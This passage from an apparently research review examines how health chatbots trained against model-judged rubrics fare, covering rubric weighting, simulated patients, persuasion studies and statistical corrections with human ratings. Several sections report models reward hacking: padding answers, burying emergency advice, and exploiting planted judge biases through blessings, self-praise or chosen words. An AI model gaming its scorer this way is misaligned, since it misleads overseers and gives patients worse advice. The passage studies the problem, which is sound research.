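| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Completeness improved and nearly everything else declined, though the declines were much smaller on HealthBench. One likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. In the rubrics used for training, 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving out something unwanted. In HealthBench the shares were 76% and 23%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it might mislead or ramble.

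The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the weighted share of safety-disclaimer criteria they met rose from 26% to 60%. The caregivers surveyed earlier often found disclaimers patronising when their question was simple, so tuning a chatbot to a rubric could unintentionally spoil its tone by adding more of them. However, no caregiver rated these answers.

The decline in factual correctness does not necessarily mean that the model became more likely to get any given claim wrong. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher share of them. The panel's instructions tied the rating to the number of errors, so an answer with 30 claims and three errors would score lower than one with 10 claims and one error, even though the error rate is the same. A patient might reasonably agree with the lower score, since any of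 the three errors could hurt her.

The comparison without a rubric also tended to favour shorter answers. The panel was told to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one, and to rate conciseness, among other qualities, before giving an overall mark. Those instructions are sensible, and excessive length was the caregivers' most common complaint, but they make the reversal less surprising.

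The study's main limitation is that its reference was a panel of models, not patients. The researchers compared the panel's marks on individual criteria with those of medical experts, using a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5, the weak judge 76.3 and the strong judge 80.2. Because the panel matched the experts hardly any better than the strong judge did, the strong judge may sometimes have been right when the two disagreed about a new credit. The researchers did not check the panel's overall preferences against people's. They trained only one model in each setting, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

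### Criteria that training never used

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) provides stronger evidence because its standard was further removed from the training. The researchers trained another small open model, Qwen3-4B, against medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness uses separate criteria, also written by physicians, to assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user, such as clearly stating that she needs emergency care. Training used neither set of criteria.

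Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The fall appeared in all three training runs and in a model twice the size. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps, so a developer who planned to stop training before the drop would have had very little time.

In reply to the test message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that advice to seek care not be buried in verbose text. In an emergency case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, content competes for attention, and here the most important advice gets less of it.

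Length alone doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter but appropriateness was still only 27.1. They blame the way a rubric adds up points. A correct decision about how urgently someone needs care may earn no more points than a reminder to drink fluids, and the reminder is much easier to learn. A chatbot can therefore make up for missing the decision by adding several reminders.

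Researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the training score changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the rubric without saying anything useful about it raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, a smaller change than the 1.1-point gain from rewording alone. Developers could run a similar check before training to see what their score would encourage.

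Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding the criteria together. Both explanations could be right, since combining the same criteria differently recovered only about a third of the loss. Neither study implies that optimisation always makes answers worse. On writing tasks, the same kind of training raised appropriateness by 16 points.

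The choice of judge for the final check also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no part in the training, measured the 28-point fall in appropriateness and a 5.5-point rise in coverage. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a fall of only 8.2 points and a rise of 17.7. A developer who trained with one company's model and checked the result with another from the same family would have seen a large gain in coverage and a modest fall in appropriateness.

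DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' marks nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 and 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect). It did worse on a group of criteria about complex responses (0.45 compared with 0.57), which may matter for answers this long. Physicians wrote the standard, but neither they nor any patients read the trained model's answers.

### Planting a bias on purpose

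In ordinary training nobody knows which biases a judge has, so the cause of a bad result is hard to identify. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues addressed this by adding a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with a normal model judge and gave a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, phrases that bless the reader, praise of the answer itself, or a particular format. They did the same with a set of general instructions.

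Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The score with the bonus kept climbing, while the score without it stalled or fell. In health, the model learned to exploit blessings after about 68 training steps and the chosen words after about 91, but self-praise only after about 460. It never exploited the format bonus, perhaps because a bias can't be rewarded until the model happens to trigger it, and the model rarely produced that format by chance.

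| Training on HealthBench | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The bonuses for words and blessings removed most of the benefit of training, and the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than before training. The damage from a judge's bias can therefore depend on what the bias rewards.

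Wang and colleagues suggest that how early a model learns to overuse a feature depends on whether the feature goes along with good answers. Early in training, answers with blessings were about as likely to succeed as answers without them, whereas answers that praised themselves were less likely to succeed. Warm phrases may therefore be among the first things a health chatbot learns to overuse, since a judge that favours them will rarely favour an obviously bad answer. This inference goes beyond what the experiment tested, because the bonus for these features was large and artificial. The score without the bonus also came from a model.

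### Results with real people

None of these medical experiments gave the trained models' answers to patients. They show that tuning a model to a rubric can make its answers worse when other models judge them, including when a model applies physicians' criteria. Patients could well agree that a 10,000-character reply to a message about a feverish baby is worse. They might not agree in milder cases, because caregivers also wanted enough explanation, and lay readers have sometimes liked the detailed answers that model judges prefer.

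Outside health, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, did test trained models on people. They had 835 US adults read short texts on ten public issues, such as whether to keep the penny, and measured how far each person's opinion moved. Training a model on persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more effective than an earlier version's. A further round of preference optimisation added only 0.03, and the true effect could easily be zero.

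This result looks like the waste that the best-of-n calculation predicts, but it doesn't test model judges, because the preferences in the last round came from how much arguments had changed people's minds in an earlier study. A model judge only screened out gibberish. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Dalmiere and colleagues describe a much larger political study that comes closer. It involved 76,977 participants and 19 language models, and one of its methods used a trained model judge to pick the most persuasive of several replies. The study found that this kind of further training and the wording of the instructions increased persuasion far more than model size did. So a model judge can sometimes choose replies that have the intended effect on real people, at least when developers build it to predict that effect. Persuasion is a risky target in health, though,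 because a more persuasive chatbot will change people's minds whether its advice is right or wrong.

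## Whether simulated patients and audiences can replace real ones

Developers can first test a retrained chatbot or a health message on simulated users to predict how patients or the public will react. This is quick and puts nobody at risk, but simulated users can replace real people only if both react in much the same way.

### How developers build a simulated patient

The language model that plays a patient usually works from a written profile, which combines clinical facts with a persona (the patient's character and way of communicating). *PatientSim* (2025) takes the facts from real medical records and varies the patient's personality, command of the language, memory of their medical history, and level of confusion. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) gives the same case to five personas who differ in medical knowledge, initial trust, concern for privacy, patience, and willingness to volunteer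 information. Because the clinical facts stay the same, a chatbot that advises an informed, unhurried persona well and a guarded, hurried one badly must be responding to the persona rather than the illness.

The parent in the invented vaccine case could have such a profile. The facts would be her daughter's coming vaccination and her sister's story. The persona might be tired, hesitant and unfamiliar with medical terms, and the developer could tell the model to write short messages and mention the sister only if asked. At each turn, the model receives this profile, the conversation so far and the chatbot's latest message, and writes the parent's reply. The chatbot receives only the reply. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which uses simulated patients to train a medical assistant, also withholds the assistant's reasoning and the scoring rubric from the simulator, so that it doesn't accidentally confirm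 a diagnosis the assistant is considering.

Some developers model the personas on people who already use their chatbot. In *SIM-UT* (2026), personas for a South African hearing programme included teachers, parents and community health workers, and personas for respiratory screening in India wrote in Hindi, Punjabi or a mixture of Hindi and English. Local experts who ran the chatbots compared the simulated conversations with real ones and requested changes until they judged the simulations representative. This is a better basis than a programmer's idea of a patient, although the users themselves did not make the comparison.

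Developers can run a patient simulator as often as they like. *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that researchers tested one triage chatbot in more than 30,000 simulated interactions. The chatbot chose the correct medical flowchart about 84% of the time and followed the steps with more than 99% accuracy. But many conversations can still cover few situations. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) discusses a study whose 60 conversations all came from two hand-written scenarios, with variations in the patient's preferences. A chatbot could do well in all 60 and still fail with patients who have other problems.

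### Passing for a real patient

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), Matos, Buege and colleagues analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Developers often test with simulated patients who are cooperative and articulate, which leaves out much of this variation.

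The team then built a simulator that models clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also used five personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians to test how four language models assessed urgency. The patient's communication style could significantly change the result. A chatbot that does well in tests with only articulate patients may therefore misjudge how urgently others need care.

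Other simulators have also passed for human. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, tested 44 patients played by GPT-4o, and participants identified their replies as artificial less often than chance. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and judged 93.8% of the patient's turns to be something a real patient could plausibly say. If errors were independent, only about half of conversations with ten patient turns would be free of implausible remarks ($0.938^{10} \approx 0.53$).

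These tests of realism share a limitation. A grader who sees one conversation at a time can notice a patient who sounds wrong, but can hardly notice that a whole kind of patient is missing. Suppose that a simulator perfectly imitates most patients but never produces a certain kind, such as people who answer in two words and leave when annoyed. If that kind makes up a share $m$ of real patients, and half of the conversations in the test are real, even a perfect grader can achieve only

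$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{2}$$

With $m$ at 10%, the limit is 55%, so a result like that of Matos and colleagues could come from a simulator that omits one patient in ten. Their simulator may well omit nobody, since they designed it for variety, but we can't tell that from the 55%.

Researchers who compared the language itself did find differences. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari found simulated patients more formal and human replies more emotionally varied. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared simulated patients with people who play patients in medical training. Most models reproduced the clinical content fairly well, but they followed the clinician's wording more closely and expressed more negative emotion than the human actors did. If a chatbot asks a vague question, such a model could give a neat answer where a person might be puzzled.

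Different measures of realism can also rank simulators differently. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 scored highest for matching people's style, but a judge found the paper's specially trained simulator harder to tell from real users, though it was still far from indistinguishable. A developer who reports a single realism score may have chosen the measure on which the simulator does best.

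### The same tasks with people and with simulators

A more demanding test gives people and simulators the same tasks and checks whether the chatbot does equally well with both. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In each task, a customer wants something, such as to change a flight or return a purchase, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Language models normally play the customers. The researchers recruited 451 people to play them in the same 165 tasks, kept the same chatbot, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators.

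The chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks. The researchers call this an "easy mode", and it results from how the simulators write.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
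| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People often started with a vague request, while simulators tended to give names, order numbers and dates right away. When the chatbot made a mistake, people complained, while simulators politely tried something else. The equivalent in health would be a simulated patient who mentions her blood thinner in the first message. A chatbot that never asks about medicines would pass that test, then fail with a patient who didn't mention the medicine because she didn't think it was relevant.

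Applying the 14-point gap to health chatbots would be wrong, because the tasks were not medical and Zhou and colleagues say each field needs its own comparison. The human customers were also acting, since none had a flight to change. The success measure has problems too. Users thought 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures were successful, and a third of those it had passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The study is good evidence that replacing people with simulators can change a chatbot's score, but weaker evidence about how many more people the chatbot helped.

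Simulated users are often meant to report how a conversation felt, and developers might hope to learn about tone and trust from these reports. When GPT-5.1 and the human customers rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the chatbot's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale's range. People who had used the chatbot often found it robotic. GPT-5.1 also overestimated how willing people were to use the chatbot again.

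Easy conversations with simulated patients hide the skills that distinguish chatbots, so they can mislead even a developer who cares only about ranking. A simulator that inflated every chatbot's score equally would still identify the best one, but easy conversations can help weaker chatbots more. In an invented example, Chatbot A asks good follow-up questions and Chatbot B asks none. With simulated patients who volunteer everything, both succeed 78% of the time. With real patients who leave things out, A succeeds 70% of the time and B 50%. A developer who tested only with the simulated patients would see a tie and might choose B because it is quicker.

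Making the simulator more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulators and had it play the customers in 50 of the tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Simulators can also make tasks too hard. The chatbot succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate people than with real people, probably because those models had trouble following the role-play instructions.

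The error also varies with who the real users are. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks from the same benchmark. Simulated users were worst at substituting for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that simulated the user changed the chatbot's success rate by up to nine percentage points. A health service in India would have less reason to trust results from these simulators than one whose users the simulators matched more closely.

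Simulating large numbers of patients can also make a result look more certain than it is. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, generated questions from 518 invented mental health patients in 48 writing styles, then used several models to judge the answers. One judge's ratings showed a chatbot recommending medical care more often to patients who gave few details than to those who gave many. Another judge's ratings of the same answers showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. The judges were small models whose ratings agreed hardly better than chance (average kappa 0.118), and newer models may do better. But statistical significance only rules out chance, and generating more questions would not remove a bias in the simulator or the judge.

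The realism of simulated patients matters more when they are used for training, because the chatbot then learns whatever works on the simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing number of studies that find prompted models predictable, cooperative and unlike people in style, yet developers still commonly train assistants with them. An assistant is unlikely to learn how to draw out a reluctant patient if it never meets one. The prompts in *ResidencyRL* are meant to prevent this by making some simulated patients evasive or unfamiliar with medical matters.

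Simulated patients are much more dependable for finding a chatbot's faults than for showing that it is ready. If a simulated patient mentions crushing chest pain and the chatbot suggests an antacid, a clinician can read the exchange and confirm the mistake, even if the patient's other messages are unrealistic. A thousand conversations without a mistake are weaker evidence, because the simulation may not include the patients who would have caused one. Developers need tests with real users to show that a chatbot is ready, and such tests are feasible. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned consenting participants to five versions of a symptom chatbot.

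### Correcting misinformation for simulated believers

Supporters of simulation can point to an August 2026 study in which people mostly preferred the system that had done best with simulated users. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, trained chatbots to correct false health claims on social media. Before each reply, the chatbot decides whether to ask the user another question or give its correction. It asks only if

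$$R_{\text{future}} - R_{\text{now}} > c \cdot n$$

where $R_{\text{now}}$ is the estimated quality of a correction given immediately, $R_{\text{future}}$ is the expected quality after another question, $n$ is the number of questions already asked, and $c$ is the cost of each. Every further question therefore has to promise a larger improvement.

GPT-4o-mini simulated nine kinds of user. Each had one of three levels of health literacy, or ability to understand health information, and was strongly committed to the false claim, hesitant about it, or open to correction. A user with low literacy and a strong belief wrote in everyday words and resisted correction, while one with high literacy might ask about study design. The chatbot did not receive these labels and had to infer what the user needed.

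A model judge scored how well the corrections suited each user. After a deduction for questions, the new method scored between 0.71 and 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for a simpler method that always asked a fixed number of questions. The new method also needed about 30% fewer turns. However, the paper's tables show that some corrections introduced factual errors, which deserve more attention than the paper gives them because suiting the reader doesn't make up for a new error. When the underlying model was Gemma, 8% to 14% of the new method's corrections contained a factual error, compared with 1% to 3% for the fixed questions. With the other two models, the new method's error rate was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

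The researchers checked the simulator by having three doctoral students rate 100 simulated conversations. The students gave the simulated users an average of 3.87 out of 5 for matching their assigned profiles and 4.64 for staying consistent. These are good scores for following instructions, but they don't show that a real person with the same literacy and beliefs would have said the same things, because no such person took part.

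Six people then compared corrections from the two methods for 50 posts, without knowing which was which, and chose the new method's correction 79.7% of the time. This is encouraging, but the number of people matters more here than the number of choices. If people were equally likely to prefer either method, at least five out of six would still favour the new one about 11% of the time. The six participants also read finished corrections instead of talking with the chatbot, so it never asked them questions, and nobody measured whether their beliefs changed.

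The exception was the only one of the six who strongly believed the false claims. She also had the lowest health literacy, and she preferred the fixed-question method's corrections because they were easier to take in, less confrontational and less reliant on official authority. In the simulation, however, strong believers were among the users for whom the new method had the clearest advantage. One person's preference can't overturn that result, but strong believers' reactions are the ones a campaign against misinformation most needs to predict. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such users may need a softer approach and that simulated users may not capture the variety of real ones.

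### Predicting the effect of a message

Health departments may want to test a slogan or leaflet on a simulated audience before paying for a campaign. The usual method is to give a language model the profiles of many people, have it answer survey questions as each of them, and repeat this with the message included. The predicted effect is the difference between the average answers with and without the message. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, instead use digital twins, models that each stand in for one particular person, to predict how effective that person will find a message. But people may find a message effective without acting on it, so even a perfect twin of this kind would not predict the message's effect on behaviour.

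Researchers often validate a synthetic audience by checking whether its answers resemble those of real people. This check can mislead, as an invented example shows. The figures are average willingness to be vaccinated, out of 100.

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Simulator A | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Simulator B | 51 | 50 | −1 |

Simulator B's answers are much closer to the real ones, but it predicts that a useful message does harm. Simulator A's answers are all ten points too high, but it gets the effect exactly right because the same error appears in both columns and cancels out.

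Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in data from an experiment that tested 11 ways to change attitudes and behaviour on climate change with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models received the participants' profiles and predicted their belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and environmental action. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, compared with 23 to 24 for standard statistical regressions. Their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by around 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. The regressions had the advantage of learning from human answers, but they also had it when predicting individual answers, where the models nearly matched them.

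Choosing the more realistic simulator could make predictions less accurate. When Li and Ji gave three models examples of answers from similar people, all three produced their most realistic answers, but the predicted effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's average error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which made the models reason from a psychological theory about values and beliefs, improved the predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. Realism is another proxy score, and a team that selected prompts by it would have chosen the examples over the theory-based prompt.

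The models were worst at predicting action, partly because they overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, and it reached 0.75 under the theory-based prompt. The same mistake would matter for vaccination, since a parent can come to believe that a vaccine is safe and still not book an appointment. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but the predictions for action showed no consistent pattern.

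These interventions were about climate, and better models have since overtaken all three of the small models used. Two further climate experiments, with 20,785 people, also showed no reliable link between realism and accuracy. Newer models may predict effects better, but a simulated audience that sounds more human would not be evidence of that. The climate results fit the earlier finding that models are poor at predicting which replies changed a Reddit poster's mind.

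### When a minority reacts differently

A message can also please most people and drive away the rest. Suppose that a vaccination message raises uptake by 2 percentage points among 80% of the public and lowers it by 10 points among the other 20%, who distrust the government and resent the message's tone. The net effect is

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-10) = 1.6 - 2.0 = -0.4 \text{ points}$$

If the message reaches 100,000 people, it gains 1,600 vaccinations and loses 2,000. A simulator that makes everyone react like the majority would predict a gain of 2,000, and the health department would approve a message that leaves 400 fewer people vaccinated.

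Partial flattening is enough to cause this mistake. Let $k$ be the share of the difference between the minority and the majority that the simulator reproduces, so that 0 means everyone reacts alike and 1 means the simulator is accurate. The real difference is 12 points, and the predicted effect is

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (2 - 12k) = 2 - 2.4k$$

This is positive until $k$ reaches 0.83, so a simulator that captured three-quarters of the minority's distinct reaction would still predict a gain from the message. A simulator that got both reactions right but included too few of the minority could also predict a gain. The break-even share is one person in six, so if the minority made up 15% of the simulated audience instead of 20%, the predicted gain would be 0.2 points.

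None of these studies measured $k$ for vaccination messages, but there are reasons to expect some flattening. Zhou and colleagues found simulated customers more uniform than real ones, and Li and Ji cite earlier simulations that matched averages but understated the differences between individuals. Developers can add a distrustful persona, as Song and colleagues did, to ensure that the audience includes the minority, but the model's prediction of how such people will react to a particular message may still be wrong.

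Real trials can miss the harm too if researchers look only at the average. If half the public is already vaccinated, a trial with the usual 5% significance threshold would need about 245,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a net loss of 0.4 percentage points. Detecting the 10-point loss within the minority would take only about 380 of its members per group, or roughly 1,900 people per group if researchers sampled the whole public. They would have to decide before the trial whose reactions to examine separately, and a varied set of simulated people could help them choose.

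## Whether human checks can correct the judges, and at what cost

Developers can keep a model judge they don't fully trust and test it against people, combine it with other judges, rewrite its rubric, change how training uses its scores, or correct those scores with a sample of human ratings. These remedies deal with different faults, and choosing the wrong one can take up a lot of people's time without fixing anything.

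### Checking one criterion at a time

A single agreement figure can hide a criterion on which the judge is useless, so Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, calibrated their judge separately on each criterion. The judge scored second opinions written by language models on difficult hospital cases, and six physicians scored the same kind of material from 0 to 3. For each criterion, the team searched for the extra instruction that brought the judge's scores closest to the physicians', then tested it on cases not used in the search.

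The average error on factual grounding fell from 1.22 points to 0.63, and on management (the plan for tests and treatment) from 0.89 to 0.50. On safety it rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.07, and on the final conclusion it stayed at 1.67. A judge that gave everything 1.5 would have done better on the conclusion, since it could never be wrong by more than 1.5. The published errors include a penalty, presumably for scores the judge failed to give, which may explain part of the 1.67. The average error across all the criteria still fell, so a developer who looked only at that average might have trusted the judge on safety.

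The successes are also less certain than they appear. The team set aside 30 cases for this final check, but most of the published averages are consistent with only six to nine ratings per criterion. A different handful of cases could have changed which criteria seemed to improve.

By checking the judge on each criterion, a developer can learn where it can work alone and where people still need to read the outputs. Few teams do anything like this. In the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 36 of 49 studies reported no test for bias, and only one tested whether the judge was biased by race, gender or income.

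### Why a panel keeps the mistakes its members share

Combining judges deals with a different fault, the quirks of a single model. Write judge $j$'s score for an answer as its true value $V$, plus an error $S$ that every judge makes, plus an error $q_j$ of its own. The average of $k$ judges is

$$\bar{J} = V + S + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j$$

As the panel grows, the judges' individual errors tend to cancel, but their shared error, $S$, stays the same size. For example, if every judge gives a long answer an undeserved extra point, the panel does too.

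In practice, judges' errors overlap only partly. If all the judges are equally inaccurate and their errors correlate at $\rho$, the panel's typical error, as a share of one judge's, is

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.6, the rough figure used earlier, three judges leave 86% of a single judge's error, ten leave 80%, and an unlimited number would still leave 77%. This may be why panels helped so little in the Rwandan study. Ten judges also cost about ten times as much as one.

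A panel may be more useful for identifying answers that need human review. When its members disagree about an answer, the developer can send it to a person. But the judges can all make the same error, so people also need to read a random sample of the answers on which the panel was unanimous. Some developers have another model review the judge's verdicts, which Li, Akhtar and colleagues call meta-evaluation. If that model was trained on much the same text as the judge, it will probably miss the same things.

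### Rubrics written with the people served

Better agreement between physicians and judges doesn't help if the rubric itself is wrong. They could all agree that a chatbot in Mumbai failed to describe American law on breastfeeding, even though that law is irrelevant there. Community members could remove such a criterion. They could also add local knowledge that the judge lacks, such as that advice on diabetes shouldn't tell Hausa readers to stop frying *tuwo shinkafa*, because people don't fry it. However, they would have to anticipate each mistake, and if a judge can't read Kinyarwanda, a better rubric won't fix that.

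Writing the criteria need not take much work. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria because most of them apply to only one conversation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured appropriateness with just 34 physician-written HealthBench criteria, which cover 3,671 conversations. A group of parents and community health workers could write a few dozen criteria that also apply to many conversations, such as "names a clinic the reader can reach" or "does not assume she can defy her family". Clinicians would then check that no criterion rewards unsafe advice, because such advice can suit local taste, as the turmeric milk that the Mumbai answer offered to a woman with possible postpartum depression may have.

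None of the studies described so far compared a community-written rubric with a professional one by asking users which picked the better answers. In the Samiksha test, the correlation between the judges and Indian raters was only about 0.13, despite advice from local health organisations. The criteria were very general, so this is weak evidence against more specific ones. It does suggest that consulting local people about a rubric can't replace having them rate answers.

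Training a model on general criteria also risks teaching it to meet them superficially. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn to satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains. Similarly, a community's criterion about respectful language could teach a model to repeat a stock phrase.

### Changing how training uses the rubric

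*Rubric Dropout*, which appeared in August 2026, aims to reduce the reward for such tricks. At each training step, the method randomly leaves out 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and all 16 are scored with the same shortened rubric so that they can be compared fairly. Because the selection changes at the next step, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time, while an answer that is good in many ways scores well under almost any selection.

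Dropping criteria independently doesn't work well when several of them cover the same point. In one medical rubric from the study, three criteria cover the fact that a childhood elbow injury becomes rare after about age five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which raises that chance to 50%.

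The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored their answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench cases. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, so developers rarely train with such a judge. The table shows the average scores Sonnet gave late in training.

| Model size (parameters) | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
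|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

These gains are small, and some may be luck, because the team trained most versions only once. It trained the 4-billion version with 50% dropout twice, and the other run scored 23.1, almost exactly the score without dropout. Dropout also hardly changed the largest model's peak score (31.2 without it and 31.5 at 50%). It mainly slowed the decline afterwards, so a developer who checked regularly with a stronger judge and stopped at the peak would have done at least as well without it.

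*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, instead changes how points are added up, since the researchers blame the usual method for the fall in appropriateness described earlier. In their protocol-level rubrics, a model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care, whatever else the answer contains.

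In an invented example, a group of criteria gives 10 points for telling a parent to have her baby seen today, 5 for naming warning signs and 5 for mentioning fluids. An answer that meets the other two criteria but doesn't tell the parent to have the baby seen today earns 10 of 20 points if the points are added up, but none under the grouped rubric.

After training with grouped rubrics, the model scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage, compared with 26.0 and 32.1 after ordinary rubric training. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote about half as much as before and met both of the physicians' criteria. But its appropriateness score was still 17 points below the untrained model's, because the group scores are added together and extra material still earns points. A simpler method, having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10, did just as well in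 medicine (36.7).

In the same paper, the researchers also trained a model to imitate good answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score matched that of the model trained with the grouped rubrics. It did worse on a medical exam and on science questions, but imitating answers chosen once still seems to have done much less damage than training to raise the score for 300 steps.

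No person rated the trained models' answers in either study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the reference scores in one and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the other. Two models also compared the grouped-rubric answers with the untrained model's answers without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek preferred the grouped-rubric answers in about two-thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 80%. Patients would have to judge the answers themselves to settle this disagreement.

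Other teams change the rubric itself. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write bad answers that still get full marks and another repair the rubric before training begins. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric writer alongside the chatbot so that the criteria get harder as the answers improve. It used the same model as judge in training and evaluation, so its results can't reveal a bias in that judge that affected both.

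### Correcting the average with a sample of human ratings

A health agency can also leave the judge as it is and measure how wrong it is. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores every answer and people rate a random sample. The agency then adds the average difference between people and judge in that sample to the judge's overall average:

$$\text{corrected average} = \bar{J}_{\text{all}} + \overline{(H - J)}_{\text{sample}}$$

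Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers, and parents rate 200 of those answers. In this sample, the judge passes 180 and the parents pass 140, so the parents' pass rate is 0.20 lower. The corrected pass rate for all the answers is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If the sample is random, this correction is right on average, whatever caused the judge's bias.

The agency could have ignored the judge and reported the parents' own result of 140 out of 200, which is also 0.70. The judge is worth including only if it makes the estimate more precise. If the parents failed 45 answers that the judge had passed, and passed five that it had failed, the margin of error is about six percentage points with or without the judge.

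A weighted version makes better use of a mediocre judge:

$$\text{weighted estimate} = \bar{H}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{J}_{\text{all}} - \bar{J}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. If the agency chooses the best $\lambda$ and the judge scores far more answers than people do, the share of human ratings saved is about $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. In the example, $r$ is 0.33, so using the judge saves about 11% of the ratings. The next table applies this to an agency that wants to estimate a pass rate of around 70% to within five points.

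| Correlation with people's ratings | Human ratings saved | Human ratings still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 323 |
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 317 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 242 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 116 |

A judge like the ones in the Samiksha test would save six of 323 human ratings, while a judge at 0.8 would save about 200. The agency can't know which kind it has until people have rated some answers.

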